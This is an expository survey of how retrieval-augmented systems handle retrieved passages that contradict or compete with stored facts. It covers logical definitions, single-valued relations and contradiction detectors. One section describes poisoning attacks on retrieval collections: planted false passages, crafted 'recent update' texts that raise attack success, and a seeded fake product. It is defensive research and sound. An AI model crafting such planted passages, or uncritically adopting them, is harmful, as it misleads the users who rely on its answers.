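# Contradicting and competing passages in retrieval-augmented systems

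## Retrieval, stored facts and planted passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages that look relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input, so that the model can answer from them. Lewis and colleagues proposed the method in 2020. Search engines with AI-written answers, customer-support assistants and research agents now use it, largely because an operator can update the document collection without retraining the model.

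Search selects passages for relevance, so it can return false ones. One safeguard is to check whether a retrieved passage contradicts something the system already stores as fact. This catches some false passages but misses those that give a different answer that could also be true, claim that something has changed, or concern something the system has no information about.

### From question to answer

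Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe the standard system in two stages. First, an encoder E turns the question q into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It does the same for each of the N documents in the collection D. A similarity function σ (often the cosine of the angle between two vectors) scores every document against the question, and the retriever R keeps the k best:

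R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

Then the generator F, which is the language model, receives the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction prompt P, and writes the answer y:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

In most experiments k is 5 or 10, so the model receives only a handful of passages from a collection that may hold millions. Neither formula accounts for whether a passage is true.

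### What a passage can be checked against

The easiest way to check a passage is to compare it with the others that the retriever returned for the same question. If nine passages give one answer and the tenth gives another, the tenth stands out. This method fails when most of the k retrieved passages are false, because a true passage then stands out instead.

A second way to check a passage is to compare it with the store, meaning whatever the system already holds as fact. The store may be a document collection, a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), or an agent's memory. Its reliability depends on how well someone maintains it. In the simplest RAG systems, the searchable collection is the only store and new text goes directly into it, so the system must check a passage before adding it or compare it with a better-maintained part of the collection.

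A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its training without any retrieved text. It covers little about private records or events after training, and retrieved text can override it rather easily. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 questions about common misconceptions, and it answered 74 correctly with no retrieval. When it was given three false passages, its answers to 56.8% of those 74 questions were no longer correct. With three ordinary Wikipedia passages as a control, the figure was 37.8%, or about 14 fewer questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, showed a similar pattern (56.3% against 41.7%). Some of the damage therefore comes from adding retrieved text at all, and the rest from the text being false.

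### The Arden Bridge

The example used from here on is invented. A store holds three facts about the Arden Bridge: it opened in 1974, Lena Hart designed it, and the toll was 2 dollars in 2019. Four new passages then arrive.

| Passage | Claim | Stored fact on the same question | Relation to the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bridge opened in 1981 | It opened in 1974 | Contradicts |
| B | Tom Reyes designed it | Lena Hart designed it | Competes |
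| C | The toll has been 5 dollars since March 2026 | The toll was 2 dollars in 2019 | Competes |
| D | A 2021 inspection found cracks | None | Unopposed |

A is a contradicting passage because a bridge opens only once, so A and the stored fact cannot both be true. B and C are competing passages. Each gives a different answer from the stored fact to the same question, but both answers can be true, since two engineers can share a design and tolls go up. D is an unopposed passage because the store holds nothing about inspections.

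The labels in the last column don't show which passage is false, so A is not necessarily the most suspect. The 1974 date may be a clerk's old typing error that A corrects. B may credit a partner whom the archive left out, or it may be invented. C may be the one passage a driver needs, or it may be a lie. If B, C or D is false, it is a non-contradicting fabrication, which a test for contradiction cannot detect.

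*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a public incident that resembles a false D. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer-protection investigation made up a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9" and seeded the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. Because the tracker didn't exist, a store of facts about real trackers would have had no entry that the reviews contradicted.

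### What an attacker can do

A poisoned passage is one that somebody planted or altered to make the system give a wrong answer. Security researchers begin from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model that most later work adopts. The attacker picks a target question ("Who is the CEO of OpenAI?") and a target answer ("Tim Cook"), then adds a few texts to the collection. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection and cannot query or change the language model. In the stricter version, the attacker also cannot query the retriever or see its parameters. The looser version assumes the attacker knows those parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever.

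An attacker can plant a text by editing a wiki page, putting up a website that a crawler will collect, or uploading a document to a company's internal knowledge base. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For a planted text to affect the answer to a question, the retriever must rank it among the top k results, and the model must then take its answer from it. Defences can therefore help at either step.

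Kumar and Sahaym (2026) point out in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that the attacker writes the whole document, including any date or author it states. The "March 2026" in passage C is therefore no more trustworthy than the rest of its text. In their threat model, the operator attaches a separate source identity to each document on arrival, and the attacker can act only through sources they own or have broken into.

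Prompt injection and denial-of-service poisoning are related attacks that appear in the same benchmarks as false claims but need different remedies. Prompt injection hides instructions to the model inside a passage, while denial-of-service poisoning tries to make the system refuse to answer. An out-of-date page can also mislead a model just as effectively as a false passage planted by an attacker.

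### Measuring detectors and attacks

Suppose a detector flags passages as planted. Its recall is the share of planted passages that it flags, and its miss rate is the share that it misses. Its precision is the share of flagged passages that are planted. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of clean passages that it flags.

When planted text is rare, a detector can have high recall and a low false-alarm rate but still have low precision. For example, given 1,000 clean passages and 10 planted ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 9 planted passages and flags 50 clean ones, so its precision is 9/59, or about 15%. Korn (2026) reports a similar gap between recall and precision in *Architecture Matters*, which used a language model as a judge to identify answers that were correct and also pointed out a contradiction. Checked against human labels,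 the judge found nearly all of these answers, but its precision was only about 48.5%.

Recall alone is weak evidence that a poisoning defence works, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. Yet of the 21 published evaluations of these defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 give no false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would use in practice. They also found that near-perfect scores often depend on how the experimenters built the poisoned test passages. When they removed only one telltale surface feature from a widely used set of planted passages, the miss rate of one published filter rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

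The usual measure for the system as a whole is the attack success rate, the fraction of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Many experimenters count a response as a success if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in its text. If that answer is 1981, then "one source claims 1981, but the records show 1974" counts as a success.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a defence called TrustRAG on 100 multi-step questions with one planted passage each, and found that its measured effect depended on how responses were scored. String matching found the attacker's answer in 60 of Llama-3-8B's responses both with and without the defence. A second language model, instructed to count only responses that endorsed the false answer, found 35 without the defence and 11 with it. The two methods differed partly because the defended system tended to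 mention the planted claim while rejecting it. Dahal and Xiong also read the changed answers by hand and confirmed that the defence had prevented 16 attacks from succeeding and caused 6 others to succeed.

### How attacks and defences fare

In early 2024, Zou and colleagues reported the result that started this line of work. They planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The system retrieved only five texts per question, so the model may have received no honest passage at all. The result is therefore better evidence of whether a model follows its sources than of how it handles a disagreement between them.

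A year later, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences under common conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the default model. The PoisonedRAG attack now succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets, and the other attacks of its kind on 51% to 97%. Two detectors that look for statistically odd text made almost no difference. TrustRAG, which filters clusters of similar passages and weighs the rest against the model's own knowledge, cut the rates to between 3% and 6%. Without using a detector, the researchers also added many more correct passages on each question to the collection, and the success rate fell to 10% or less for all but one of these attacks, which still reached 20%.

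Korn varied the system's design but used GPT-5-mini throughout. Each of 921 questions had one planted passage, either a plainly written false statement or a crafted one that dismissed the correct answer as outdated. The table gives attack success only for questions that the system answered correctly without the planted passage and for which that passage reached the system.

| System design | Plain false passage | Crafted false passage |
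|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG: one search, ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic: the model runs its own further searches | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate: one model instance per passage, then discussion | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive: the model writes code to sift whole articles | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The recursive system did best, but it worked from about 2,600 passages instead of ten, so Korn's design cannot show whether it reasoned better or the extra passages simply diluted the planted ones. It took about 80 seconds per question, compared with 6 for standard RAG. The debate system's results are weaker evidence, because Korn's version failed to commit to an answer on 41.4% of questions even without planted passages.

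Newer models still have this problem. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five kinds of single planted passage on eight models across three question sets. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, a passage that merely asserted the false answer succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions, while one that presented it as a recent update succeeded on 69% to 91%. The paper scored answers by string matching, so the true rates may be lower, but the gap is large. Passage C in the Arden Bridge example also claims that something has changed, which is harder for a model to reject than a flat denial of its stored facts.

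Their defence results are less consistent than those of Zhang and colleagues. With GPT-5.2 under TrustRAG, the update-style passage still succeeded on 69% to 74% of questions. One likely reason is that TrustRAG's filter looks for clusters of similar passages, and a single passage doesn't form a cluster. AstuteRAG, a defence in which the model reconciles the passages with its own knowledge, cut the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to 12% or less, but left rates of 31% to 77% on the smaller GPT-5-mini. Parametric knowledge can apparently be a good check on retrieved passages if the model has enough of it and uses it.

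Even agents that search at length can be misled by a single planted document. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, spreads the evidence for each answer over many ordinary records, such as ledgers and delivery logs, and then adds one document that states a wrong answer outright. With that document added, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the truthful records were still in the collection, and the agents had often fetched some of them. But no single record stated the right answer, so an agent had to combine several to detect the conflict, and most stopped searching before they did.

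## What makes two statements contradict or merely compete

A reader often can't tell whether two sentences contradict each other without facts that neither states, just as the agents in DRNOISE had to combine several records to notice a conflict. A definition of contradiction therefore has to specify what role those facts play.

### Contradiction with and without background knowledge

In logic, a text T contradicts a statement H when T entails not-H, written T ⊨ ¬H. H is then false in every possible situation where T is true. "The bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" contradict each other if they refer to the same bridge at the same moment, because the word "not" alone rules out both being true.

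Few disagreements between documents are that simple. *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) compares two pairs of sentences about Mozart. In the first pair, one sentence says he was born in Salzburg and the other says he was born in Vienna. In the second, one says he visited Salzburg and the other says he visited Vienna.

The two sentences about his birth contradict each other and the two about his visits don't, although the grammar of the two pairs is much the same. What separates them is the reader's knowledge that people are born once and can travel as often as they like. Ritter and colleagues call such background knowledge K. On their definition, T and H can be perfectly consistent by themselves and still contradict each other given K:

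(K ∧ T ⊨ ¬H) or (K ∧ H ⊨ ¬T)

The symbol ∧ means "and". In classical logic each half of this formula implies the other, because both mean that K, T and H cannot all be true.

For Mozart's birth, the background knowledge K has to contain three facts: "Mozart" means the same person in both sentences, a person has only one birthplace, and Salzburg and Vienna are separate places. If any of these facts is missing, the contradiction can't be derived, and if any is wrong, there may be no contradiction. So when a system finds K, T and H inconsistent, at least one of the three contains an error, and the error may be in K.

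K can also contain rules that connect different relations. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) added false facts to short family stories. For example, to a story in which A was B's sister, they added that B was A's parent. These facts concern different relations, but the rules of kinship don't allow both to be true. A checker with a full set of kinship rules caught at least 99.8% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of clean stories. Kinship is unusually easy because a short list of rules covers nearly all of it, and nobody has written such a list for most subjects.

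### A looser definition

De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, consider the strict definition too narrow to be useful. They count two sentences as contradictory when both are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Their example is "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally". Both could be true if each sold the other a boat, but a reader who saw them in reports of the same sale would conclude that somebody had mixed up the names.

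The looser definition still requires both sentences to concern the same event, and judging whether they do often takes knowledge of the world. A text that places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas contradicts one that places it in Washington, because he was assassinated only once. But a report of a deadly attack on an Iraqi convoy near Beiji and a report of one near Adhaim probably describe two attacks, since such attacks were frequent at the time.

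De Marneffe and colleagues also count contradictions between reported claims. For example, eyewitnesses said that a man jumped over a ticket barrier, while leaked documents suggested that he walked into the station casually. Each report can be accurate about what its source said, but the two accounts of the man's behaviour conflict. This matters for retrieved text, where a passage may read "according to a local historian, the Arden Bridge opened in 1981". A checker that considered only the whole sentence would find nothing wrong with it, because the historian may have said so.

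The looser definition is still conventional in work on natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Its weakness is that two statements can count as contradictory even when an extra fact would reconcile them. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, give the example of Cassie, who hates coffee and buys it every day. The two statements are consistent if she buys it for her colleagues. Chan et al. asked 13 models to write reconciling explanations for 195 pairs that a judge model had labelled contradictory. For about 62% of the pairs, the judge found that the explanation from the best model, GPT-5.6-sol, was consistent with the first statement and, combined with it, implied the second. The pairs came from a set chosen because people disagreed about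 them, so this figure may not hold for clear-cut cases.

Adding an explanation cannot resolve a strict contradiction. If K, T and H cannot all be true, a fourth statement does not change that, so at least one of the three must be rejected or revised. For instance, someone who wants to accept both statements about Mozart's birthplace has to argue that there were two Mozarts, which means changing K.

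"Contradicting passage" here follows Ritter and colleagues' definition. The two definitions differ less in practice than they appear to, because a system is rarely certain of its background knowledge. Ritter and colleagues, for example, attach probabilities to their conclusions.

De Marneffe and colleagues also collected 131 naturally occurring contradictions from news articles, Wikipedia and other sources. Of these, 29% involved mismatched numbers, 21% differences in wording that no simple list of opposites would catch, 18% explicit negation and 13% conflicts that take world knowledge to notice. Many arose because the facts were still coming in, as when a death toll rises. One example pairs a report of "more than 50" dead with an investigation that had confirmed 28 dead "thus far". This probably isn't a contradiction under the strict definition, since 28 confirmed deaths are compatible with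 a higher true total.

### Relations that allow one value

The fact that did most of the work in the Mozart example is that a person has only one birthplace. A relation R is single-valued, or functional, if it never links the same subject x to two different values:

∀x, y₁, y₂: R(x, y₁) ∧ R(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

The relation "was born in", unlike "visited", is single-valued as long as the values are all of one kind, such as cities. Once a relation is marked as single-valued, a system can use one stored value to rule out every other. For example, if Mozart was born in Salzburg, and Salzburg is not Vienna, he was not born in Vienna.

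Text on the web contains too many relations to label by hand, so Ritter and colleagues built AuContraire, a system that estimates which ones are single-valued. It uses triples of subject, relation and value that the program TextRunner had extracted from sentences on 117 million web pages. AuContraire bases its estimates on how the counts are distributed across the values for each subject.

| Relation and subject | Values found, with number of extractions |
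|---|---|
| Mozart was born in | Salzburg 66, Germany 3, Vienna 1 |
| John Adams was born in | Braintree 12, Quincy 10, Worcester 8 |
| Mozart lived in | Vienna 20, Prague 13, Salzburg 5 |

Let n be the total number of extractions for a subject and k the number that give the most common value. For Mozart's birthplace, n is 70 and k is 66. If the relation is single-valued and the name belongs to one person, only one value is correct, and the system assumes that it is the most common one. The others are then errors, and k follows a binomial distribution, where p is the share of extractions that are correct:

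P(k, n | one value) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the relation allows many values, the most common one usually has a smaller share. In AuContraire, Ritter and colleagues model that share with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over values from 0 to 1, fitted to their data.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.9 and that, for a relation with many values, every k from 0 to n is equally likely. The birthplace counts are then about six times as probable if there is one true value (8.8%) as if there are many (1.4%). For the cities Mozart lived in, where k is 20 and n is 38, the probability of the counts is about 4 in a billion if there is one true value and 2.6% if there are many, so the relation almost certainly has more than one value.

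By the same calculation, John Adams appears to have had several birthplaces. The trouble is with the name, which belongs to more than one person. AuContraire therefore estimates two things together: θ_R, the probability that relation R is single-valued, and θₓ, the probability that the name x refers to only one individual. Write L(R, x) for the probability, judging by the counts for x alone, that R has one value and x is one individual. The system begins with random values of θ and then alternates between two averages:

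θ_R = Σₓ L(R, x) · θₓ / Σₓ θₓ

θₓ = Σ_R L(R, x) · θ_R / Σ_R θ_R

The system gives less weight to names that look ambiguous when it estimates whether a relation is single-valued, and less weight to relations that look many-valued when it estimates whether a name is ambiguous. The estimates settled after five rounds. Ritter and colleagues ran the system on the 1,000 most frequent relations and kept the 20 that scored highest, 15 of which were single-valued.

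Lin, Mausam and Etzioni improved on this in *Identifying Functional Relations in Web Text* (2010) by checking what kind of value each sentence gives. "Published in" is single-valued when the value is a year, but a book can be published in many languages. Their system, Leibniz, also used clean lists of people, places and other things from Freebase, a public knowledge graph. It scored 0.88 on a standard summary of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods.

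They also describe a problem that more counting can't fix. People who collect things usually collect many, but a text tends to mention a collection only when one item makes the news, so "collects" looks single-valued in text although it isn't. The same can happen in a knowledge graph. Jwa and colleagues treat a relation as single-valued if at least 99% of its subjects in the graph have only one value, and flag any context that gives a subject a second value. If the archive behind the Arden Bridge store had a form with space for one designer per bridge, "designed by" would pass the 99% rule only because of the form, and passage B, which names Tom Reyes, would count as a contradiction.

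A single-value rule also applies to few facts. Jwa and colleagues examined the small sets of facts that their system selected to answer questions from two standard benchmarks. The rule covered only 2.2% of the mentions of facts about named things, and applying it turned up no second value among them. Chatbot memory systems such as *D-SMART* (2025) use the same idea for facts like a person's birth date.

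### Why most apparent contradictions are false

AuContraire could use its 20 relations to search the web for subjects that had two or more values where there should be one. Ritter and colleagues expected contradictions but mostly found statements that were consistent. They list four main causes of these apparent contradictions.

| Cause | Example of two compatible statements | What a system must know |
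|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Mozart died of renal failure; Mozart died of kidney failure | The two terms mean the same |
| Parts and wholes | Alan Turing was born in London; Alan Turing was born in England | London is in England |
| Different types of value | A person was born in a city; the same person was born in a certain year | A place and a date answer different questions |
| Shared names | John Smith was born in 1883; John Smith was born in 1997 | These are two people |

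Only 110 pairs (1.2%) in a hand-labelled sample of 8,844 were genuine contradictions. Labellers checked the original web pages where necessary.

The counting method makes the share look smaller than it might otherwise. Five of the 20 relations were not single-valued. Counting pairs also gives great weight to subjects with many values, which are more likely to have ambiguous names. A subject with 20 values produces 190 pairs, while one with two values produces a single pair. Even so, a detector that flagged every mismatch in this sample would have been wrong almost 99 times out of 100.

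AuContraire filtered the pairs using synonym dictionaries, a list of places and the ambiguity estimates described above. At its best balance of precision and recall, it found 29% of the genuine contradictions, and 48% of the pairs it flagged were genuine. Names shared by different things caused 49% of the remaining false alarms, missing part-whole relations 34%, missing synonyms 14% and extraction errors 3%. The list of places contained 41% of the locations that came up.

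A 2026 language model covers far more synonyms and places than those lists did, so such errors should be much rarer now. That advantage doesn't extend to a private store, where two employees may share a name or an internal code may stand for part of a larger project.

The rarity of real contradictions would hurt a better detector's performance too. On an artificial test set in which half the pairs were genuine contradictions, Ritter and colleagues found that AuContraire reached 92% precision at 51% recall, but on the natural mix it reached 62% precision at 19% recall. De Marneffe and colleagues found that, in their development data, sentence pairs with matching verbs and subjects but different objects were contradictory 55% of the time. Their pairs came from test sets for textual inference, which probably explains most of the difference from 1.2%.

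### A checklist

These causes of error can be turned into five questions to ask about a passage and a stored fact:

1. Are they about the same entity?
2. Do they state the same relation?
3. Does that relation allow only one value?
4. Are the two values incompatible, and not synonyms or a part and its whole?
5. Do they apply to the same time and scope?

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the passage contradicts the stored fact. The list covers disagreements over the value of a relation, the kind that matters most for question answering. Plain negation ("Hart did not design the bridge") and conflicts between different relations, as in the kinship stories, need separate rules.

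Question 5 goes beyond what Ritter and colleagues tested, since they either left time conditions to the extraction software or ignored them. The later annotation rules in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which cover contradictions within a single model response, require both claims to share the same conditions, time and measurement convention. *MemGraphRAG* (2026), which builds a knowledge graph from documents, instructs its conflict-detecting agent that two facts do not conflict if they cover periods that don't overlap.

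Many sentences don't say what period they cover, which makes it hard to tell whether they contradict each other. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that there is no accepted way to formalise the time span of a claim such as "unemployment is falling".

Applied to the Arden Bridge, the checklist gives these results:

| Question | A: opened in 1981 | B: Tom Reyes designed it | C: toll of 5 dollars since March 2026 | D: cracks found in 2021 |
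|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same entity? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same relation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No stored fact to compare |
| Only one value? | Yes | No | Yes, at any one time | – |
| Incompatible values? | Yes | Yes, they are different people | Yes | – |
| Same time and scope? | Yes | Yes | No, 2019 and 2026 | – |
| Result | Contradicts | Competes | Competes | Unopposed |

Small changes in wording can alter the result. If the bridge closed for rebuilding and opened again in 1981, A is about the reopening and fails question 2. If the store described Hart as the sole designer, B would contradict it, because "sole" rules out any other designer.

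Passage C would be harder to classify if it gave the toll as 5 dollars without a date. Under *MemGraphRAG*'s instructions, a conflict over time can arise when dates are missing as well as when periods overlap. That is a cautious choice for a program that then examines the conflict further. Under the definition used here, an undated toll of 5 dollars does not contradict a toll of 2 dollars in 2019, since both can be true. It would contradict a stored statement that the toll has never changed.

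The checklist can also go wrong because some of its answers come from the passage itself. C avoids contradiction because of its date, which its writer chose.

### When the store holds no fact

Passage D stops at question 2 because the store contains nothing about inspections. The conclusion a system should draw depends on how it treats missing facts. Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from the store is unknown, while under the closed-world assumption it is false. An airport departure board follows the closed-world assumption. The board is supposed to be complete, so if it lists no flight to Oslo this evening, a traveller can conclude that there isn't one.

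Few document collections or knowledge graphs are complete in that sense, so the open-world assumption suits them better. The lack of a record of a 2021 inspection may mean that none took place, or that nobody added the report.

Systems do not always make this distinction. Kekatos and colleagues describe fact-checking methods that score a claim by looking for paths in a knowledge graph that support it. People routinely take a missing path as a sign that the claim is false, although under the open-world assumption it is not. Their survey lists this among the field's open problems and proposes separating "refuted" from "unsupported". They note that checking whether a claim conflicts with known facts is a consistency problem, while finding support for it is a retrieval problem.

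A single-valued relation gives a system a limited way around the open-world assumption. If the store gives 1974 as the year a bridge first opened, the system can reject 1981 without a stored statement that the bridge did not open that year, because a bridge first opens only once. It can treat its knowledge of the opening date as complete, provided that the stored date is right. It cannot do this for the bridge's designers, because a bridge can have more than one.

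An operator can change this by declaring part of the store complete. If the archive were guaranteed to list every designer of every bridge, that guarantee would be part of K, and B would become a contradicting passage. But the system would also reject true additions, such as a partner missing from the archive, so the guarantee makes sense only where someone keeps the list complete.

### Why sources disagree

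Logic can show that two statements are incompatible but not why they differ, and the right answer often depends on the reason. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into five types according to their search results and specifies how a model should respond to each type. Trained annotators assigned a type to each of 458 questions, using about nine Google results per question.

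| Type | Example question | Relation between the answers | How the model should respond | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Same answer, perhaps in more or less detail | Answer directly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Different, but all can be correct | Combine them | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Sources take opposing sides | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
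| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | The answer has changed over time | Prefer the latest | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | At least one source is probably wrong | Ignore the wrong source | 5 |

Telling a model the correct type of conflict raised the share of appropriate responses by 24 percentage points on average, so the distinctions are useful in practice. Because Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce disagreement, their counts don't measure how often each type occurs in ordinary searches. Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. It would be more common in a deliberately poisoned collection.

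The types do not correspond exactly to contradicting and competing. Complementary answers compete, since all of them can be true. Cattan and colleagues class outdated answers as incompatible because they ask which answer is correct now. Under the checklist, however, "35 countries" and "38 countries" are compatible if each was right when its author wrote it, so they compete. Opinions and research findings can contradict or compete. Two studies of fasting may contradict each other, or they may only compete because they examined different patients.

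The labels also depend on information outside the texts. If passage C were a lie, it would still look exactly like an update to an old toll, and a system that followed the rule for outdated information would prefer it. Only someone who knew the real toll could label it misinformation.

Models often predict the wrong type of conflict even when nobody has planted any passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model that Cattan and colleagues tested, chose the right type for 65.3% of the questions. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 406 of those questions. The same model scored 61.3%, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%. Every system did badly on misinformation, but the test included only four such questions, too few to support a firm conclusion.

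Khatri and colleagues also tested models that return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, using the question of whether all the search results for a query could be correct. In a development sample, one of these models, Jev 1.13, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary answers and 0.69 for conflicting opinions. When Khatri and colleagues used its outputs to determine the type of conflict, they classified 89 of 102 questions with conflicting opinions as complementary. These errors may not be entirely due to the model, because Cattan and colleagues' test is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers, and it isn't obvious how to apply that to a debate over fasting.

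People can apply the categories fairly consistently, at least with training. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used the same five types for a benchmark of 736 questions, and its reviewers agreed on the type 94.8% of the time. In a separate review of the paper's training data, agreement was 83.5%.

### What "compete" means

"Compete" has no settled technical meaning, and researchers use "conflict" for several different things. Mishra and colleagues distinguish complementary answers from conflicting ones, while Cattan and colleagues count both as conflicts. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) uses the word more broadly still. One of its examples is the question "What is the occupation of George Washington?", for which one source describes the first American president and another describes a jazz trombonist born in 1907.

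A statement competes with a stored one, as the term is used here, when it gives a different answer to the same question and both can be true. Whether two statements compete therefore depends on the question as well as on the statements. "Tom Reyes designed the bridge" competes with "Lena Hart designed the bridge" as an answer to "Who designed it?", but "Tom Reyes painted the bridge" doesn't, because it answers a different question.

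Passages about the two George Washingtons, the president and the trombonist, only seem to compete. Once a system distinguishes the men, it has a separate question about each, with one answer. If the store covers only the president, nothing in it competes with or contradicts the passage about the trombonist. A system that failed to tell the men apart might compare their birth years, 1732 and 1907, and report a contradiction.

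## How contradiction detectors work

A system needs a stored fact to compare a passage with before it can apply the checklist's five questions. A contradiction detector starts with only the passage, so it first searches the store for facts that might conflict with it, then classifies each pair of passage and fact. Both steps miss contradictions, and the classification step can't catch those the search missed.

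### Searching for the conflicting fact

The search is necessary because there are too many pairs to check. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions among 1,755 clauses from a local government's staff policies, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Checking a single new passage takes only one comparison per stored text, but that is still millions of comparisons for a collection like Wikipedia.

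Detectors therefore tend to use the same kind of vector search that retrieves passages for a question. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that checks each new piece of a document, up to 1,000 characters long, before storing it. The system finds the 30 most similar stored pieces, drops any that come from the same file or have a cosine similarity below 0.55, and passes the rest to a language model one pair at a time. In a test with 860 new pieces, only 617 pairs reached the language model.

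Similarity is a poor way to find contradictions, though. Suppose a new passage gives a town 1,200 residents in 2010, and the store holds one sentence that agrees and another that gives 1,400. Both sentences are about equally similar to the new passage. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) describes a test of this kind built from real Wikipedia edits, in which cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of queries. This does no harm if the system passes both sentences to the classifier. But if the store holds many sentences that agree with the new passage, they can fill every place in the results, and the conflicting sentence then doesn't reach the classifier.

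Banerjee and Usbeck's remedy is to add a measure of disagreement to the similarity score. A trained encoder describes each text by n slots, which are roughly the things a text might specify. For each slot i it gives a commitment aᵢ between 0 and 1, for whether the text fills the slot, and a value vᵢ, for what fills it. The clash between a query q and a stored text d is then

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ(q) · aᵢ(d) · ‖vᵢ(q) − vᵢ(d)‖²

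and the search ranks texts by cosine similarity plus a multiple of K. Two paraphrases have the same values, so K is close to 0. K should also be close to 0 when one text leaves a slot empty, as the store does for an unopposed passage. In practice the trained models filled every slot, so this part of the design doesn't seem to work as intended. The method still ranked the contradiction first about three times as often as the previous best one, largely by keeping track of numbers.

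Sami and colleagues tried a simpler method. A language model writes a sentence that would contradict the clause, and the search looks for texts similar to that sentence as well as to the clause. For a clause that forbids leave in an employee's last two weeks, the model writes one that permits it. On the local government's policies, the top 20 results then included a correct match for 88% of planted contradictions, up from 81%. They also added a one-sentence description of each clause's context to the clause, which raised that share from 74% to 98% on a university's regulations but only from 80% to 81% on the government's policies.

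### Two tests of search and classification together

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, measured how often agents' memory systems detect conflicts in the text they store. They planted 50 errors in clinical guidelines on hypertension, such as a blood-pressure target of under 160/100 instead of under 130/80. Six existing memory systems detected between 2% and 14% of the errors, while the researchers' own system, MOSAIC, detected 66%.

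MOSAIC checks each new item for conflicts with its nearest neighbours in memory, whereas the others mostly store whatever arrives. This probably explains much of that gap. The model may also explain part of it, since MOSAIC ran on Qwen3.5-plus and the others on the older GPT-4o. The test counted only the errors caught, so MOSAIC's false-alarm rate is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues attribute about 60% of MOSAIC's 17 misses to search, because the conflicting statement was not among the neighbours it retrieved. In the rest, the wrong number was plausible enough that the language model didn't treat it as a contradiction.

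In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues searched for naturally occurring contradictions. One Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year the French crown created the title Duke of Châtellerault. That was actually the first duke's birth year, and the text of the articles dated the title to 1515. A fact-checker that looks for support for the 1492 date stops when it finds the table, but Semnani and colleagues' system, CLAIRE, keeps searching for evidence against the claim and uses what it has found to choose its next query.

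CLAIRE checked 700 facts sampled at random from English Wikipedia and flagged 44. People confirmed that 23 of these contradicted another statement in the encyclopedia. The estimated share of all facts with such a contradiction is therefore 3.3%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true share is probably higher, since CLAIRE must have missed some. Any system that uses Wikipedia as its store will therefore sometimes find that a true passage contradicts that store.

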